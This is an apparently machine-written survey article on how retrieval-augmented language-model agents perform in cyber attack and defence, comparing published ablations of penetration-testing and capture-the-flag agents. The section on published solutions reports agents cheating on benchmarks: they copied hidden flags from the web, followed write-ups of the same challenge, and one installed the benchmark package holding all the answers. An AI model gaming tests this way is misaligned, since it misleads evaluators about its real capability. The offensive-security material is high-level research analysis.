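# Retrieval-augmented language-model agents in cyber attack and defence

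## What retrieval adds to a language-model agent in security work

A retrieval-augmented language-model agent is a program that carries out a task step by step and searches a collection of documents as it goes. A large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text, chooses each step. People build such agents both to break into computer systems and to protect them. The documents may be records of known software flaws, accounts of past attacks or guides to safe configuration, and most are public. Since about 2023, when the first security agents appeared, researchers have tried to measure how much retrieval helps an agent and whether it helps attackers or defenders more.

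A language model by itself takes one input and returns one output. An agent runs the model in a loop, in which it issues an action through a tool, reads the result and decides the next step. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 100 peer-reviewed papers, describes this as a cycle of observing, reasoning and acting that may repeat many times before the agent finishes. An agent checking a server might list the running programs, notice an outdated one, look up its known flaws, install the update and list the programs again to confirm. Because of the loop, the agent can search for answers to questions that come up while it works. Researchers use the word "agent" loosely. In 54 of the 100 papers a single agent does everything, and in the other 46 several agents divide the work.

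### How a search works

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the technique retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They distinguished the knowledge a model stores in its numerical weights during training from the knowledge in a separate store of text that it can search. Their store was Wikipedia, cut into 21 million passages of about 100 words. On a set of real questions typed into Google, their system gave exactly the right answer 44.5% of the time, compared with 34.5% for a far larger model that relied on training alone. They also showed that replacing the store updates what the system can answer without retraining. This is the main attraction for security work, where the facts change daily.

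Building the store comes first. The system splits each document into passages, and a second model, an embedding model, turns each passage into a vector. A vector here is a list of numbers, and passages on similar matters get vectors that point in similar directions. When the agent sends a query, the embedding model turns that into a vector too, and the system compares it with the stored ones. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the query vector *q* and the passage vector *d*:

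$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two vectors, so that only direction counts. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. With *q* = (3, 4) and *d* = (4, 3), the products add up to 24 and each vector has length 5, which gives 24/25, or 0.96. Real vectors have hundreds of entries or more. (Lewis and colleagues ranked passages by the top of the fraction alone, a common variant.)

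The system then copies the few highest-scoring passages into the model's input, next to the question. The model's weights don't change, so once the passages drop out of the input, the agent has to search again or rely on notes it made.

Suppose an agent has to secure a company's file server, and its knowledge base (the store of documents that it searches) holds a hardening guide, a published list of settings and measures that make a system harder to attack. The agent finds that anyone on the internet can try passwords against the administrator's account. It searches for "limit remote administrator access", and the system returns these scores, invented for the illustration:

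| Passage in the hardening guide | Similarity to the query |
|---|---|
| Turn off direct remote login for the administrator account | 0.86 |
| Accept remote logins only from the company's own network | 0.79 |
| Give administrators a separate account for everyday work | 0.71 |
| Keep system logs for at least 90 days | 0.34 |

If the system passes the top two passages to the agent, the agent changes the two settings and tests whether the old way in still works. The third passage is sound advice, but it never reaches the model. If the company's one administrator works from home, following the second passage locks her out. The score measures only similarity of topic, not whether a passage is true, current or suited to this server.

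Searching by similarity of topic also works poorly for exact identifiers, which are very common in security texts. CVE, the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can use), numbers its entries, and two entries whose numbers differ by a digit may be otherwise unrelated. Borah, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Adapting Large Language Models to Emerging Cybersecurity using Retrieval Augmented Generation*, measured the effect with 466 true-or-false questions about CVE entries and a small model from 2024. Without retrieval, the model answered "false" every time and scored 59.2%. Ordinary vector search lowered the score slightly, to 57.6%. Adding a keyword search, which favours passages that share rare words with the query, raised it to 62.5%, and also favouring passages that contained the exact CVE number raised it to 72.7%.

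With the same model and documents, the quality of the search alone changed the score by 15 points. When a study finds that retrieval does not help, the cause may therefore be poor search. Borah and colleagues also gave the model context they had prepared by hand, and it scored 82.8%. This setup is close to oracle retrieval, a test condition in which the agent receives the relevant document directly, so search cannot fail.

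More elaborate designs try to fix these weaknesses. Graph-based retrieval stores things and the relations between them, such as which product contains which flaw, and follows those links, whereas ordinary search compares passages one at a time. *From Local to Global* (Edge, Trinh and colleagues, 2024) also used a model to summarise clusters of related things, in order to answer questions about a whole collection. In self-checking retrieval, the model checks its own search. The model in *Self-RAG* (2023) learns to signal whether it needs to look something up, and then whether the passage is relevant and supports the answer. Security researchers have adopted both ideas, including Shao, Xi and colleagues (2025) in *CRAKEN*, whose agent searches accounts of how people solved earlier security problems.

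### Four routes for knowledge

A knowledge base adds to the information every agent already has from its model's training. That information is broad and available without a search, but it stops at a cutoff date, and people cannot easily inspect it or correct individual facts in it.

The owner of a curated knowledge base can add a new advisory or delete a bad page, and an experimenter can remove the knowledge base to test how the agent performs without it. Of the 100 papers Nie and colleagues sampled, 30 describe agents that search an external store before interpreting a case, and 25 use stores of vulnerability knowledge.

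Live web search reaches far more documents, including some published an hour ago. It complicates experiments because the web changes between runs and may well contain the solution to the test problem.

An agent's memory of its own earlier work, unlike its other sources, is not public. Nie and colleagues describe RefPentester, an agent that stores experience from failed actions so that it repeats fewer mistakes. For an attacker, such notes on one company's network could be more useful than any public document, and the defender cannot look them up.

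An agent can get the same information from retrieval or from training. Some agents have accounts of solved security problems in their knowledge bases, while Cyber-Zero, another system in the review, used such accounts to generate training data. An agent without a knowledge base may therefore have learned much of what the knowledge base contains. When researchers compare an agent with and without retrieval, they measure what retrieval adds to training, which may be close to nothing for an old and famous flaw.

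A model whose training data ended in December 2025 has no CVE entries from 2026 in its weights, so its agent must look up a new flaw or discover it afresh. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* that more than 100,000 entries had been disclosed in 2026 by mid-November, and Jørgenrud (2026), in *Antallet kjente sårbarheter har eksplodert*, put that at more than double the figure for 2025. Much of the rise came after March, since NIST (2026), the US standards agency, had counted only about a third more submissions in the first three months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025.

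Security people divide vulnerabilities in a similar way. A zero-day is a vulnerability the defender does not yet know about. A one-day has been disclosed, but some systems still have it because their owners have not installed the fix. Public records cannot describe a zero-day, though an account of a similar flaw may help an agent find it. Defenders can use the public record of a one-day to learn what to patch, and attackers can use the same record to learn where to look.

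### Who wrote the documents, and for whom

CVE records are the most common reference point. Each covers one vulnerability, and organisations around the world publish them. According to the CVE Program's *About CVE*, security and IT professionals use the records to make sure they are discussing the same issue. The records can be brief. NIST runs a second catalogue, the National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Working only from public material, NVD analysts classify the type of weakness, tag the references and search the internet for more. NIST also adds severity scores and lists of affected products.

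NIST added details to nearly 42,000 vulnerability entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind. Since 15 April 2026, it has prioritised entries that meet its criteria for widespread impact and listed the rest without adding details immediately. An agent that retrieves one of these less detailed entries may learn little from it, even if it is the right document.

Other sources come from security practice and training. In a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, a security exercise, the player recovers a hidden string from a vulnerable system. Players often publish write-ups explaining how they did it, and accounts of how someone exploited a real flaw are also called write-ups. In a penetration test, a system's owner commissions an attack on it to find weaknesses. Testers draw on archives of exploits, including proofs of concept, which are code or input showing that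 a vulnerability can be triggered. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of the methods that intruders have used in real attacks.

| Source | Written for | What a defender gets | What an attacker gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE records | Security and IT staff | Which systems need attention | Which flaws a target may still have |
| Exploit archives | Penetration testers and researchers | A way to check whether a flaw is real on their own system | A starting point for a break-in |
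| CTF write-ups | Players and students | An understanding of how a kind of flaw arises | Practice in exploiting it |
| MITRE ATT&CK | Staff who detect and describe intrusions | Names for what they see, and gaps in their monitoring | A list of methods that have worked |
| Vendor advisories | The product's customers | The affected versions and the fix | The versions to look for until customers update |
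| Hardening guides | System administrators | Settings to apply | Settings that careless administrators leave open |

Every row of the table has an entry in both of the last two columns. The worry that security information also helps attackers is an old one, and the CVE Program's *Frequently Asked Questions* include "Can't hackers use this to break into my network?" In *LLM agents security duality*, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) argue that the abilities that help an agent recognise a threat also make it more destructive in an attack.

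Some documents help one side more than the other. An administrator can apply a hardening guide line by line, but an attacker learns from it only which weaknesses might have been left unfixed. A CTF write-up is more useful to an attacker, because it usually stops once the player has the hidden string, before most of the defender's work begins. Playbooks, which both attackers and defenders write, go further and set out a whole procedure in order.

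### What different studies can answer

The simplest way to find out what a knowledge base contributes is an ablation, an experiment that removes one component of a system and measures the change. Researchers give an attacking agent the same challenges with and without its knowledge base and compare how many it solves. The comparison shows only whether that knowledge base, searched in that way, helps that model. It does not show how the agent used what it found. Nie and colleagues warn that success at the final task does not establish whether an agent used its evidence faithfully.

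Other researchers leave out search and vary how much they tell the agent about a vulnerability, from nothing to a full description. This measures how much the knowledge helps once the agent has it, which gives a rough upper limit on how much any search could help.

Defensive work needs its own tests because it has no hidden string to recover. A patch must fix the vulnerability without breaking the program, and a detector must catch real intrusions without raising false alarms. Gains in attack may not carry over to defence. Other tests plant false, or "poisoned", documents where agents will retrieve them and measure how much the agents' performance suffers.

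Unlike these designs, contests and mathematical models include attackers and defenders at the same time, so they can show who benefits from a knowledge asymmetry, a difference between what the two sides know or can look up. This matters for differential access, the policy of giving defenders a capability or information earlier or more fully than others. Records of real attacks can show what intruders looked up outside the laboratory, but nobody can rerun an attack without the lookup to see what difference it made.

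## Tests of attacking agents with and without a knowledge base

Ablations of attacking agents have given conflicting results. In one set of tests, agents exploited vulnerabilities about 20 percentage points more often with a knowledge base than without one. In another, four of six agents scored higher without one. Much of the conflict comes from what each knowledge base contained and how closely it matched the targets. Some of it is probably due to chance, because most of the tests are small.

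### Hints from write-ups

Shao and colleagues built CRAKEN by adding a search step to an existing agent, D-CIPHER, in which one model plans and hands out tasks to others. Each time the planner hands out a task, CRAKEN searches a collection of 1,298 CTF write-ups and passes on a short hint based on what it finds. They tested it on NYU CTF Bench, a set of 200 challenges from the CSAW competitions, and kept all CSAW write-ups out of the collection so that the agent could read about similar problems without finding the answers.

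D-CIPHER solved 19% of the challenges (38) when running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. CRAKEN solved 21% with ordinary vector search and 22% (44) when it also searched a graph of linked concepts. Shao and colleagues describe the 22% as the best result on this benchmark at the time.

Whether six is a lot depends on the standard error, which measures how far an observed difference typically strays from the true one by chance. For two success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, each from *n* independent attempts, it is

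$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

With rates of 0.19 and 0.22 and 200 attempts each, the standard error of the difference is 4.0 percentage points, larger than the 3-point gain. Within two standard errors either way, the usual rough range, the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 11.

The formula overstates the uncertainty a little here, since both agents faced the same challenges and a paired comparison would be more precise. Shao and colleagues compared three agents and found four challenges that only D-CIPHER solved. If that count refers to the graph version of CRAKEN, then CRAKEN missed at least four challenges that D-CIPHER solved, and must have solved at least ten that D-CIPHER missed to finish six ahead. Fourteen tosses of a fair coin would split 10 to 4 or more unevenly about 18% of the time. Pairing therefore makes the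 evidence for retrieval somewhat stronger, but still inconclusive.

CRAKEN scored lower with other stores. It solved 17.5% of the challenges with 4,656 snippets of code, 16% with 135 short exploit scripts, and 15.5% with all three stores together. Shao and colleagues conclude that step-by-step accounts guide an agent better than code does, and that mixing stores without careful selection does harm. Both ideas are plausible, but the losses are no more certain than the gain. Even the best and worst configurations, at 22% and 15.5%, differ by only 1.7 standard errors, and chance alone would produce some gap between the extremes of half a dozen configurations.

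Shao and colleagues also tried five different models, with ordinary search over the write-ups. Three did slightly better with retrieval and two did worse. GPT-4.1, for example, went from solving 13.5% of challenges to 11.5%. Together, the five models solved 127 challenges out of 1,000 attempts without retrieval and 129 with it.

The search itself appears to have been poor. Only 43.8% of the retrieved documents passed CRAKEN's own relevance check, and 72.7% of the hints it drafted failed a check on whether the documents supported them. After a failed check, the system searched or wrote again, which costs money. The average cost of a solved challenge rose from $0.52 to $0.68 with ordinary search and to $0.86 with the graph. Timing may also matter. The solve rate was 17% when the planner, rather than the models carrying out the tasks, received the retrieved material.

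Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges*, got a larger gain from similar material. They first tested models' existing technical knowledge. They extracted nearly 2,000 points of knowledge from more than 1,000 write-ups and wrote a multiple-choice question and an open question for each. Models usually chose the right multiple-choice answer, but did much worse when they had to work out for themselves which knowledge fitted a situation, especially in harder challenges.

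Retrieval can help even when it returns nothing new to the model, because the model may know a technique but fail to recognise that a challenge calls for it. Ji and colleagues built their agent, CTFAgent, to address this problem. It searches once when it reads a challenge's code, to find similar flaws, and again when it has proposed an attack, to find how others carried out similar attacks.

With GPT-4-Turbo, CTFAgent solved 73 of 100 challenges on InterCode-CTF, a fairly easy set, and 59 when Ji and colleagues switched retrieval off. On the harder NYU CTF Bench, it solved 18 of 200 with retrieval and 13 without. The first gain is about 2.1 standard errors and the second about 0.9. Retrieval raised the number of InterCode-CTF challenges in which the agent at least identified the flaw from 76 to 82, so more of the benefit came from turning a correct diagnosis into a solution.

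Better tools helped about as much as retrieval. With retrieval but without its improved command line and more advanced analysis software, CTFAgent solved 61 of the easier challenges and only 8 of the harder ones. Ji and colleagues ran each challenge once. They also compared CTFAgent's results with the scoreboard of picoCTF 2024, a contest with nearly 7,000 participants, where 19 solved challenges would put it in the top 23.6%. They did not test a version without retrieval there, so the ranking is evidence only for the system as a whole. In some cases, they saw inaccurate search results mislead the agent.

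### Six frameworks without their knowledge bases

*Hackers or Hallucinators?*, by Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), is mainly about wrong directions. They ran 13 open-source frameworks for automated penetration testing on the same model, DeepSeek-Chat-v3.2, and the same 22 web challenges. A framework is the software around the model that organises its planning, memory and tools. Each framework tried each challenge twice and earned 2, 3 or 5 points for each success, depending on difficulty, for a maximum score of 130. Readers can use these rules to work back from points to successful attempts. Peng and colleagues then reran six of the frameworks that had knowledge bases, this time with the knowledge bases removed.

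| Framework | Score with knowledge base | Score without | Successes in 44 attempts, with | Successes without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTFSOLVER | 88 | 84 | 34 | 32 |
| LuaN1ao | 83 | 90 | 30 | 32 |
| XBow-Competition | 77 | 71 | 30 | 28 |
| CyberStrikeAI | 55 | 61 | 23 | 25 |
| H-Pentest | 48 | 49 | 20 | 20 |
| Cruiser | 42 | 57 | 17 | 24 |

Peng and colleagues conclude that external knowledge bases often bring negative returns. Four of the six frameworks did score higher without their knowledge base. But LuaN1ao's improvement from 83 to 90, one of the two that they single out, comes from two extra successes, one of them on a hard challenge worth five points. Excluding Cruiser, the other five frameworks succeeded in 137 of 220 attempts both with and without their knowledge bases. On these figures, the evidence of harm comes almost entirely from Cruiser, and the other five give no sign of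 an effect in either direction.

Peng and colleagues found in the logs that the agents rarely searched, which may explain why there was so little effect. LuaN1ao completed a search in only half of its 44 logs, and even in the log where it searched most, searches made up only 1.8% of its tool calls. Cruiser completed one in nine logs. Removing a knowledge base that an agent never opens can change the result only by chance. This kind of ablation therefore tests both whether the documents are useful and whether the model searches them.

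CTFSOLVER avoids the problem by automatically trying its stored proofs of concept on each page it finds, instead of leaving the choice to the model. Of the six frameworks, it made the most direct use of its knowledge base and was one of the two that scored lower without one.

When the agents did search, the results often didn't fit the target. Cruiser's store included sample passwords, and according to Peng and colleagues the agent relied on them so heavily that it got stuck at simple login pages. Without the samples, it found working credentials through its own testing. This explains individual logs convincingly but the total less completely, because Cruiser gained seven successes and had searched in only nine logs. Either the searches in those nine logs caused nearly all of the difference, or the passwords also reached the agent another way, or part of the difference was due to chance.

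Peng and colleagues also describe subtler failures. In one challenge, two frameworks retrieved material on an irrelevant weakness in login tokens and spent time on it before moving on. In another, the agent looked up the right kind of flaw, but the material did not cover the unusual variant it faced. The agent took the absence of a matching example as evidence that the flaw was of some other kind, so a document on the right subject still did harm. In a third challenge, an agent retrieved two possible leads, tested one, and never came back to the other.

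Peng and colleagues make an exception for known CVEs, but it rests on one challenge. The target ran an outdated web server with a publicly recorded vulnerability. All 13 frameworks and two simpler baseline agents tried it twice each, for 30 attempts. In 17 attempts the agent named the right CVE but could not build a working exploit, and in five it did not identify the CVE. The other eight succeeded, and CTFSOLVER was the only system to succeed both times. Its developers had put a proof of concept for this vulnerability into its knowledge base. Without the knowledge base it failed both times, and those two failures equal its four-point loss in the table.

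The one clear benefit in these tests came from a document that was nearly the answer itself. Based on this result, Peng and colleagues recommend regularly updated stores of CVE knowledge. Their reasoning is sound for vulnerabilities disclosed after a model's training, but two attempts at one challenge are weak evidence.

The baselines were two general-purpose coding agents, Kimi CLI and Claude Code, running on the same DeepSeek model with a short instruction and ordinary tools. They scored 72 and 69, both higher than nine of the 13 specialised frameworks. XBow-Competition, which is built on Kimi CLI, scored 77 with its knowledge base and 71 without it, compared with 72 for Kimi CLI alone. Any benefit from the knowledge base amounted to about two successful attempts.

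The main scores reported for VulnBot and xOffense, two other systems from 2025, do not show how much retrieval contributed. VulnBot scored 27 in tests by Peng and colleagues, who did not run it both with and without a knowledge base. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists xOffense at 72.72% on the AutoPenBench benchmark. However, xOffense's developers had further trained its underlying model on penetration-testing data, so the score reflects knowledge from that training as well as anything the system retrieved.

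### A knowledge base close to the targets

The strongest results in favour of retrieval come from Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation*. They tested agents on 70 web systems with known vulnerabilities, in two stages. The agent first had to find the vulnerability and name its CVE number, then carry out the attack. If it failed the first stage, Yu and colleagues told it the number so they could still test whether it could exploit the flaw. They ran two frameworks on two models, each with and without what they call a verified empirical knowledge base, which supplied standard templates for proofs of concept.

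| Framework and model | Named the vulnerability, without | Named it, with | Exploited it, without | Exploited it, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hexstrike-AI, Gemini 3 Pro | 54.3% | 87.1% | 61.4% | 81.4% |
| Hexstrike-AI, GPT-5 | 47.1% | 80.0% | 54.3% | 77.1% |
| CyberStrikeAI, Gemini 3 Pro | 61.4% | 84.3% | 55.7% | 77.1% |
| CyberStrikeAI, GPT-5 | 45.7% | 87.1% | 44.3% | 64.3% |

In every row, the agent exploited 14 to 16 more of the 70 systems with the knowledge base than without it. For Hexstrike-AI with Gemini 3 Pro, the gain is about 2.7 standard errors. Yu and colleagues then ran five frameworks on 50 of the systems, and all five improved, but by different amounts. Hexstrike-AI went from 33 successful exploits to 45, and NeuroSploit, a more tightly constrained agent, went from 27 to 31.

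These gains are large and consistent, but the knowledge base may have contained the answers. Although Yu and colleagues do not give its size or list which entries match which targets, several details suggest a close match. All the targets are publicly documented vulnerabilities, the knowledge base held templates for exploiting such vulnerabilities, and the team prepared background texts together with the test systems. The naming scores are the strongest evidence. An agent got credit only for the correct CVE number, and agents with the knowledge base named it on 80% to 87% of the systems. General advice on web security would be unlikely to produce that many exact numbers. The test was probably close to oracle retrieval, with the right document easy to find.

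On that reading, the result shows how much a matching document helps once the agent has it, but not what an agent would gain from searching a large archive of mixed quality. The version without the knowledge base also had some help, since every agent that missed the vulnerability learned its CVE number before the second stage. The test therefore compares having the number alone with having the number and a template, which makes it similar to tests such as CyberGym and BountyBench that vary how much the agent is told.

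Even with a template from the knowledge base, the agents in the table each failed to exploit between 13 and 25 of the 70 systems. Yu and colleagues attribute much of the remaining difference between frameworks to how they handle long and noisy error messages. They acknowledge that the gains show how far models depend on existing exploit templates, and suggest that future tests give the agent only the location and general category of a flaw.

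### Relevance, verification and size

The CyberStrikeAI framework appears on both sides of the dispute. It succeeded slightly less often with its own knowledge base in the tests by Peng and colleagues, and much more often with the matched knowledge base supplied by Yu and colleagues. This is not a controlled comparison, because the models and targets also differed, but it makes the conflicting results hard to attribute to agent design alone.

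Dividing each difference by its standard error helps to compare how reliable the main results are. A value of about 2 or more is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

| Test | Without knowledge base | With | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAKEN with graph retrieval | 38 of 200 | 44 of 200 | +0.7 |
| CTFAgent, NYU CTF Bench | 13 of 200 | 18 of 200 | +0.9 |
| CTFAgent, InterCode-CTF | 59 of 100 | 73 of 100 | +2.1 |
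| Cruiser | 24 of 44 | 17 of 44 | −1.5 |
| The other five frameworks of Peng and colleagues | 137 of 220 | 137 of 220 | 0 |
| CyberStrikeAI, GPT-5, matched knowledge base | 31 of 70 | 45 of 70 | +2.4 |
| Hexstrike-AI, Gemini 3 Pro, matched knowledge base | 43 of 70 | 57 of 70 | +2.7 |

These figures are easiest to reconcile if the relevance and reliability of a knowledge base matter more than its size. Peng and colleagues similarly recommend that developers prioritise validated, well-matched proofs of concept over scale.

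None of the tests suggests that a knowledge base helps more simply because it is larger. CRAKEN scored lower with its store of code than with its store of write-ups, although the code store was more than three times as large. It scored lowest with all three stores combined, which held over 6,000 entries. As noted, these differences are within the range of chance.

Relevance to the task is the best-supported explanation for why some knowledge bases helped more than others. The clearest gains came from the two that matched their tasks, the one built by Yu and colleagues and the single entry in CTFSOLVER's store. Format does not explain these gains, because CRAKEN's 135 exploit scripts were also ready-made attacks and did not help with challenges they did not fit.

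The case for verification is weaker because nobody has varied it separately. Yu and colleagues used a knowledge base that was both verified and closely matched, so their test cannot show which property was responsible for the result. The failures that Peng and colleagues describe mostly involve documents that were true but did not apply. Cruiser's sample passwords, for example, were accurate but belonged to other systems. (Deliberately falsified documents are a separate problem, with their own tests.) Separating the effects of verification and matching would require running the same agent with two knowledge bases, one containing correct but poorly matched documents and the other containing well-matched documents with errors.

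Retrieval also helps only if the agent needs it. Peng and colleagues write that retrieved material should add to what the model can already do instead of repeating it. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) gives an example from outside security, in which a small model that had to answer only from retrieved text scored lower with accurate documents than with none, on facts it already knew. The instruction explains part of this, since the model obeyed it even when the documents were useless, and an attacking agent is normally free to ignore what it finds. Still, the result shows that accurate retrieval can lower a model's score. Ji and colleagues would add that knowing a fact is different from seeing that it applies, so a reminder can help even a model that already knows everything in the store.

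### How far scores move from run to run

Standard errors cover only part of the uncertainty. An agent can take a different path each time it runs, and small differences in set-up can change its score by more than retrieval does. In the known-CVE challenge, six systems succeeded in only one of their two attempts. Peng and colleagues attributed those successes to luck in constructing the exploit.

Differences between laboratories can be larger still. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) also tested D-CIPHER with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on NYU CTF Bench. They report a score of 10.56%, while Shao and colleagues report 19% for the same agent and model. Lee and colleagues counted a challenge as solved if any of three attempts succeeded, which should raise the score. They used 180 of the challenges, after repairing or dropping faulty ones, and that may explain some of the gap. The gap of more than eight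 percentage points is nearly three times the gain that Shao and colleagues attribute to graph retrieval. With GPT-4.1 the results are much closer, at 14.44% for Lee and colleagues and 13.5% for Shao and colleagues, so no constant correction would reconcile the two sets of scores.

Comparing one group's published score for an agent with retrieval to another group's score for an agent without it therefore gives very little information about the effect of retrieval. Only a comparison within one laboratory, on the same challenges and with the same settings, is informative, and it needs repeat runs. Reducing the standard error of CRAKEN's comparison to 1.5 points, so that a three-point gain would stand out, would take roughly 1,450 independent attempts in each condition, or more than seven runs through the 200 challenges. Shao and colleagues report no repeat runs for their main results, Ji and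 colleagues ran each challenge once, and Peng and colleagues ran each one twice.

### Published solutions to the test problems

People publish the answers to capture-the-flag challenges, so an agent with retrieval can score higher by looking them up. Lee and colleagues demonstrated this effect by giving D-CIPHER access to web search, which nearly doubled its success rate across three models, from 12.59% to 24.07%.

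Lee and colleagues then read the logs and found 71 cases of what they call cheating. In 63 the agent copied the hidden string from a web page or other outside source, and in eight it followed a write-up of the same challenge. One agent installed the benchmark's software package, which contained all the answers. The rise in the success rate corresponds to 62 additional solves, so the 71 cases could in principle account for all of it, but Lee and colleagues do not say how many of them led to a solve that the agent would otherwise have missed. The agents fetched the answers during the test, which is a different fault from memorisation, the term He and colleagues use for these cases, and has a different remedy.

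Looking things up is legitimate in itself. Human players search the web constantly, and real attackers will use a published exploit when there is one. Lee and colleagues also describe a run in which the agent consulted general tutorials and then solved the problem by analysis. A test that includes the solution measures whether an agent can find and use a known answer, which is a fair question about one-day vulnerabilities. The results are misleading when people take them as evidence about new problems.

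Solutions can also be in the model's training data. Lee and colleagues entered agents in five live contests from 2025, whose challenges had no published solutions yet. The agents solved 6.3% of them, compared with 14.4% on NYU CTF Bench, which uses challenges from 2017 to 2023. Ratings by the contest-tracking site CTFtime suggest that the two sets are broadly similar in difficulty, but those ratings are coarse, and Lee and colleagues call their analysis suggestive. When they told agents not to use anything they remembered about the assignment, solves fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. The instruction also told agents to rely only on their own reasoning, which may have discouraged them from using legitimate general knowledge.

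Contamination can bias an ablation in either direction. Retrieval looks better than it is if the knowledge base contains a challenge's solution, and worse if the training data does, because the agent without a knowledge base has already been trained on the material. Shao and colleagues left the CSAW write-ups out of the knowledge base but could not remove them from Claude's training data. Peng and colleagues used challenges from a set written specially by penetration-testing companies and kept private until its release, with files marked with a request that AI developers not train on them. These precautions lower the risk of training contamination but do not rule it out.

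An agent can also solve a challenge without carrying out an attack. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined the full records of 1,435 attempts at 240 challenges by six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They used two models as judges to trace where the hidden string that solves each challenge first appeared, and whether the agent had exploited anything beforehand. They found a real exploit behind only 62% to 87% of the recovered strings, depending on the benchmark. When they counted only those, every model's score fell by 17% to 23%, and the ranking of the models changed.

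Models recalled the answer from memory in only a minority of the unsupported successes. Among 127 strings that first appeared in a model's own reasoning, human reviewers judged that the model had worked out 115 and recalled nine from training. More often, the string turned up in the target system without any demonstrated attack, as can happen when a challenge leaves it exposed. Security researchers who checked a sample agreed with the automated verdict in 93.5% of the genuine solves and 86.7% of the solves without an exploit. This method detects remembered answers better than remembered techniques that the agent then carries out, so it cannot establish an upper limit on what training data contributes.

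Milner and colleagues' method would improve comparisons of agents with and without retrieval, although they did not make such a comparison themselves. A knowledge base might increase the number of real exploits or only the number of shortcuts, and the usual score does not distinguish between the two.

### Whether newer models gain less

Peng and colleagues' tests with other models cannot show whether a knowledge base becomes less useful as models learn more in training, because the frameworks kept their knowledge bases throughout. Some results suggest that it does. In the known-CVE challenge, the frameworks running on DeepSeek-Chat-v3.2 mostly failed unless they had the matching proof of concept, but XBow-Competition succeeded more reliably when it was moved to Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. In general, the choice of model also mattered far more than the knowledge base. XBow-Competition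 scored 55 with GPT-5.2 and 99 with Opus 4.6, while removing its knowledge base had lowered its score by six points.

Other evidence suggests the opposite. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, both much newer than the GPT-4-Turbo that Ji and colleagues used, gained 20 points or more from Yu and colleagues' matched knowledge base. Shao and colleagues argue that stronger models benefit more because they make better use of the retrieved material, but their results hardly show this, since GPT-4o gained one point from retrieval and the stronger GPT-4.1 lost two.

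In the tests by Milner and colleagues, the typical model without a specialised knowledge base recovered the hidden string in 86% or 87% of its attempts on two of the four benchmarks. Retrieval could therefore add at most 14 percentage points on those two. This limit complicates comparisons over time, because a shrinking gain on old benchmarks may mean only that the benchmarks have become too easy.

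An ablation in *GARAGE* (July 2026) found no overall benefit from retrieval in a related task. The system draws attack graphs, which map the steps an intruder could take to reach a goal, but does not carry out attacks. Across 320 experiments in each condition, covering four automotive cases, it averaged 46.6 on one quality score with combined graph and vector retrieval and 47.8 without retrieval. The margin of error was ±5.9 points. Scores for individual cases changed more when retrieval was removed, with one falling from 47.1 to 41.6 and another rising from 66.4 to 70.6. *GARAGE* attributes the differences mainly to how detailed the available knowledge is, not to the search method.

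The argument for retrieval applies to both strong and weak models when vulnerabilities were disclosed after the model's training. None of these ablations tests that case cleanly. A clean test would give an older and a newer model the same knowledge base and use targets whose vulnerabilities became public after both models had finished training.

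## Tests that vary how much the agent is told about a vulnerability

In these tests, researchers give the agent information directly, as in oracle retrieval, so the results show roughly how much perfect retrieval could help. *AgentXploit* (2026) uses the term "oracle diagnostic" for the version of its test that supplies the true description of each flaw.

Suppose an agent succeeds in a share $p_0$ of tasks without a document and $p_1$ with it, and its search finds the document in a share $r$ of tasks. If a failed search does no harm, retrieval raises the success rate by

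$$r\,(p_1-p_0)$$

These tests give the agent the document, so $r$, the chance of retrieving it, is 1, and they measure $p_1-p_0$, the gain in success rate from having it. If a description raises success from 10% to 60%, the formula predicts that a search that finds it half the time will add 25 percentage points. Real searches may well do worse than this, because wrong documents sometimes mislead agents, as Peng and colleagues saw, and the documents for hard targets may be harder to find.

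### One-day vulnerabilities with and without a description

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test on 15 vulnerabilities in real software, 14 from the CVE catalogue and one from an academic paper. The agent, running on GPT-4, had five attempts at each. It exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) when it was given a description of the vulnerability and one (7%) when it wasn't. Even with so few vulnerabilities, the gap is about seven standard errors.

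Eleven of the 15 vulnerabilities became public after GPT-4's training data ended, and the agent exploited nine of those when given the description. The test therefore covers flaws the model cannot already know, which the ablations of knowledge bases mostly did not cover. The 87% is the share of vulnerabilities that the agent exploited in at least one of five attempts. Single attempts succeeded 40% of the time.

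Fang and colleagues gave the same descriptions to nine other models, including GPT-3.5 and several open models of the time, and none exploited any of the vulnerabilities. The descriptions did not help these models because they could not act on them.

The agent could search the web in both conditions, but without a description it had to work out what to look for. Given five attempts at each case without a description, it identified the right vulnerability at least once in a third of the cases, but exploited only one of the vulnerabilities it identified. A description therefore seems to supply more than the name of the flaw. Fang and colleagues saw the agent without a description try variations of one type of attack instead of moving on to another. They concluded that finding a vulnerability is harder than exploiting it.

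CVE-Bench, a later test on severe flaws in web applications, also has versions with and without a description of the vulnerability. According to *CyberEvolver* (2026), an audit found that the original grading could credit attacks that had never run, which might have overstated performance by 32.5%. The developers have since corrected the grading.

### Four amounts of information about the same flaw

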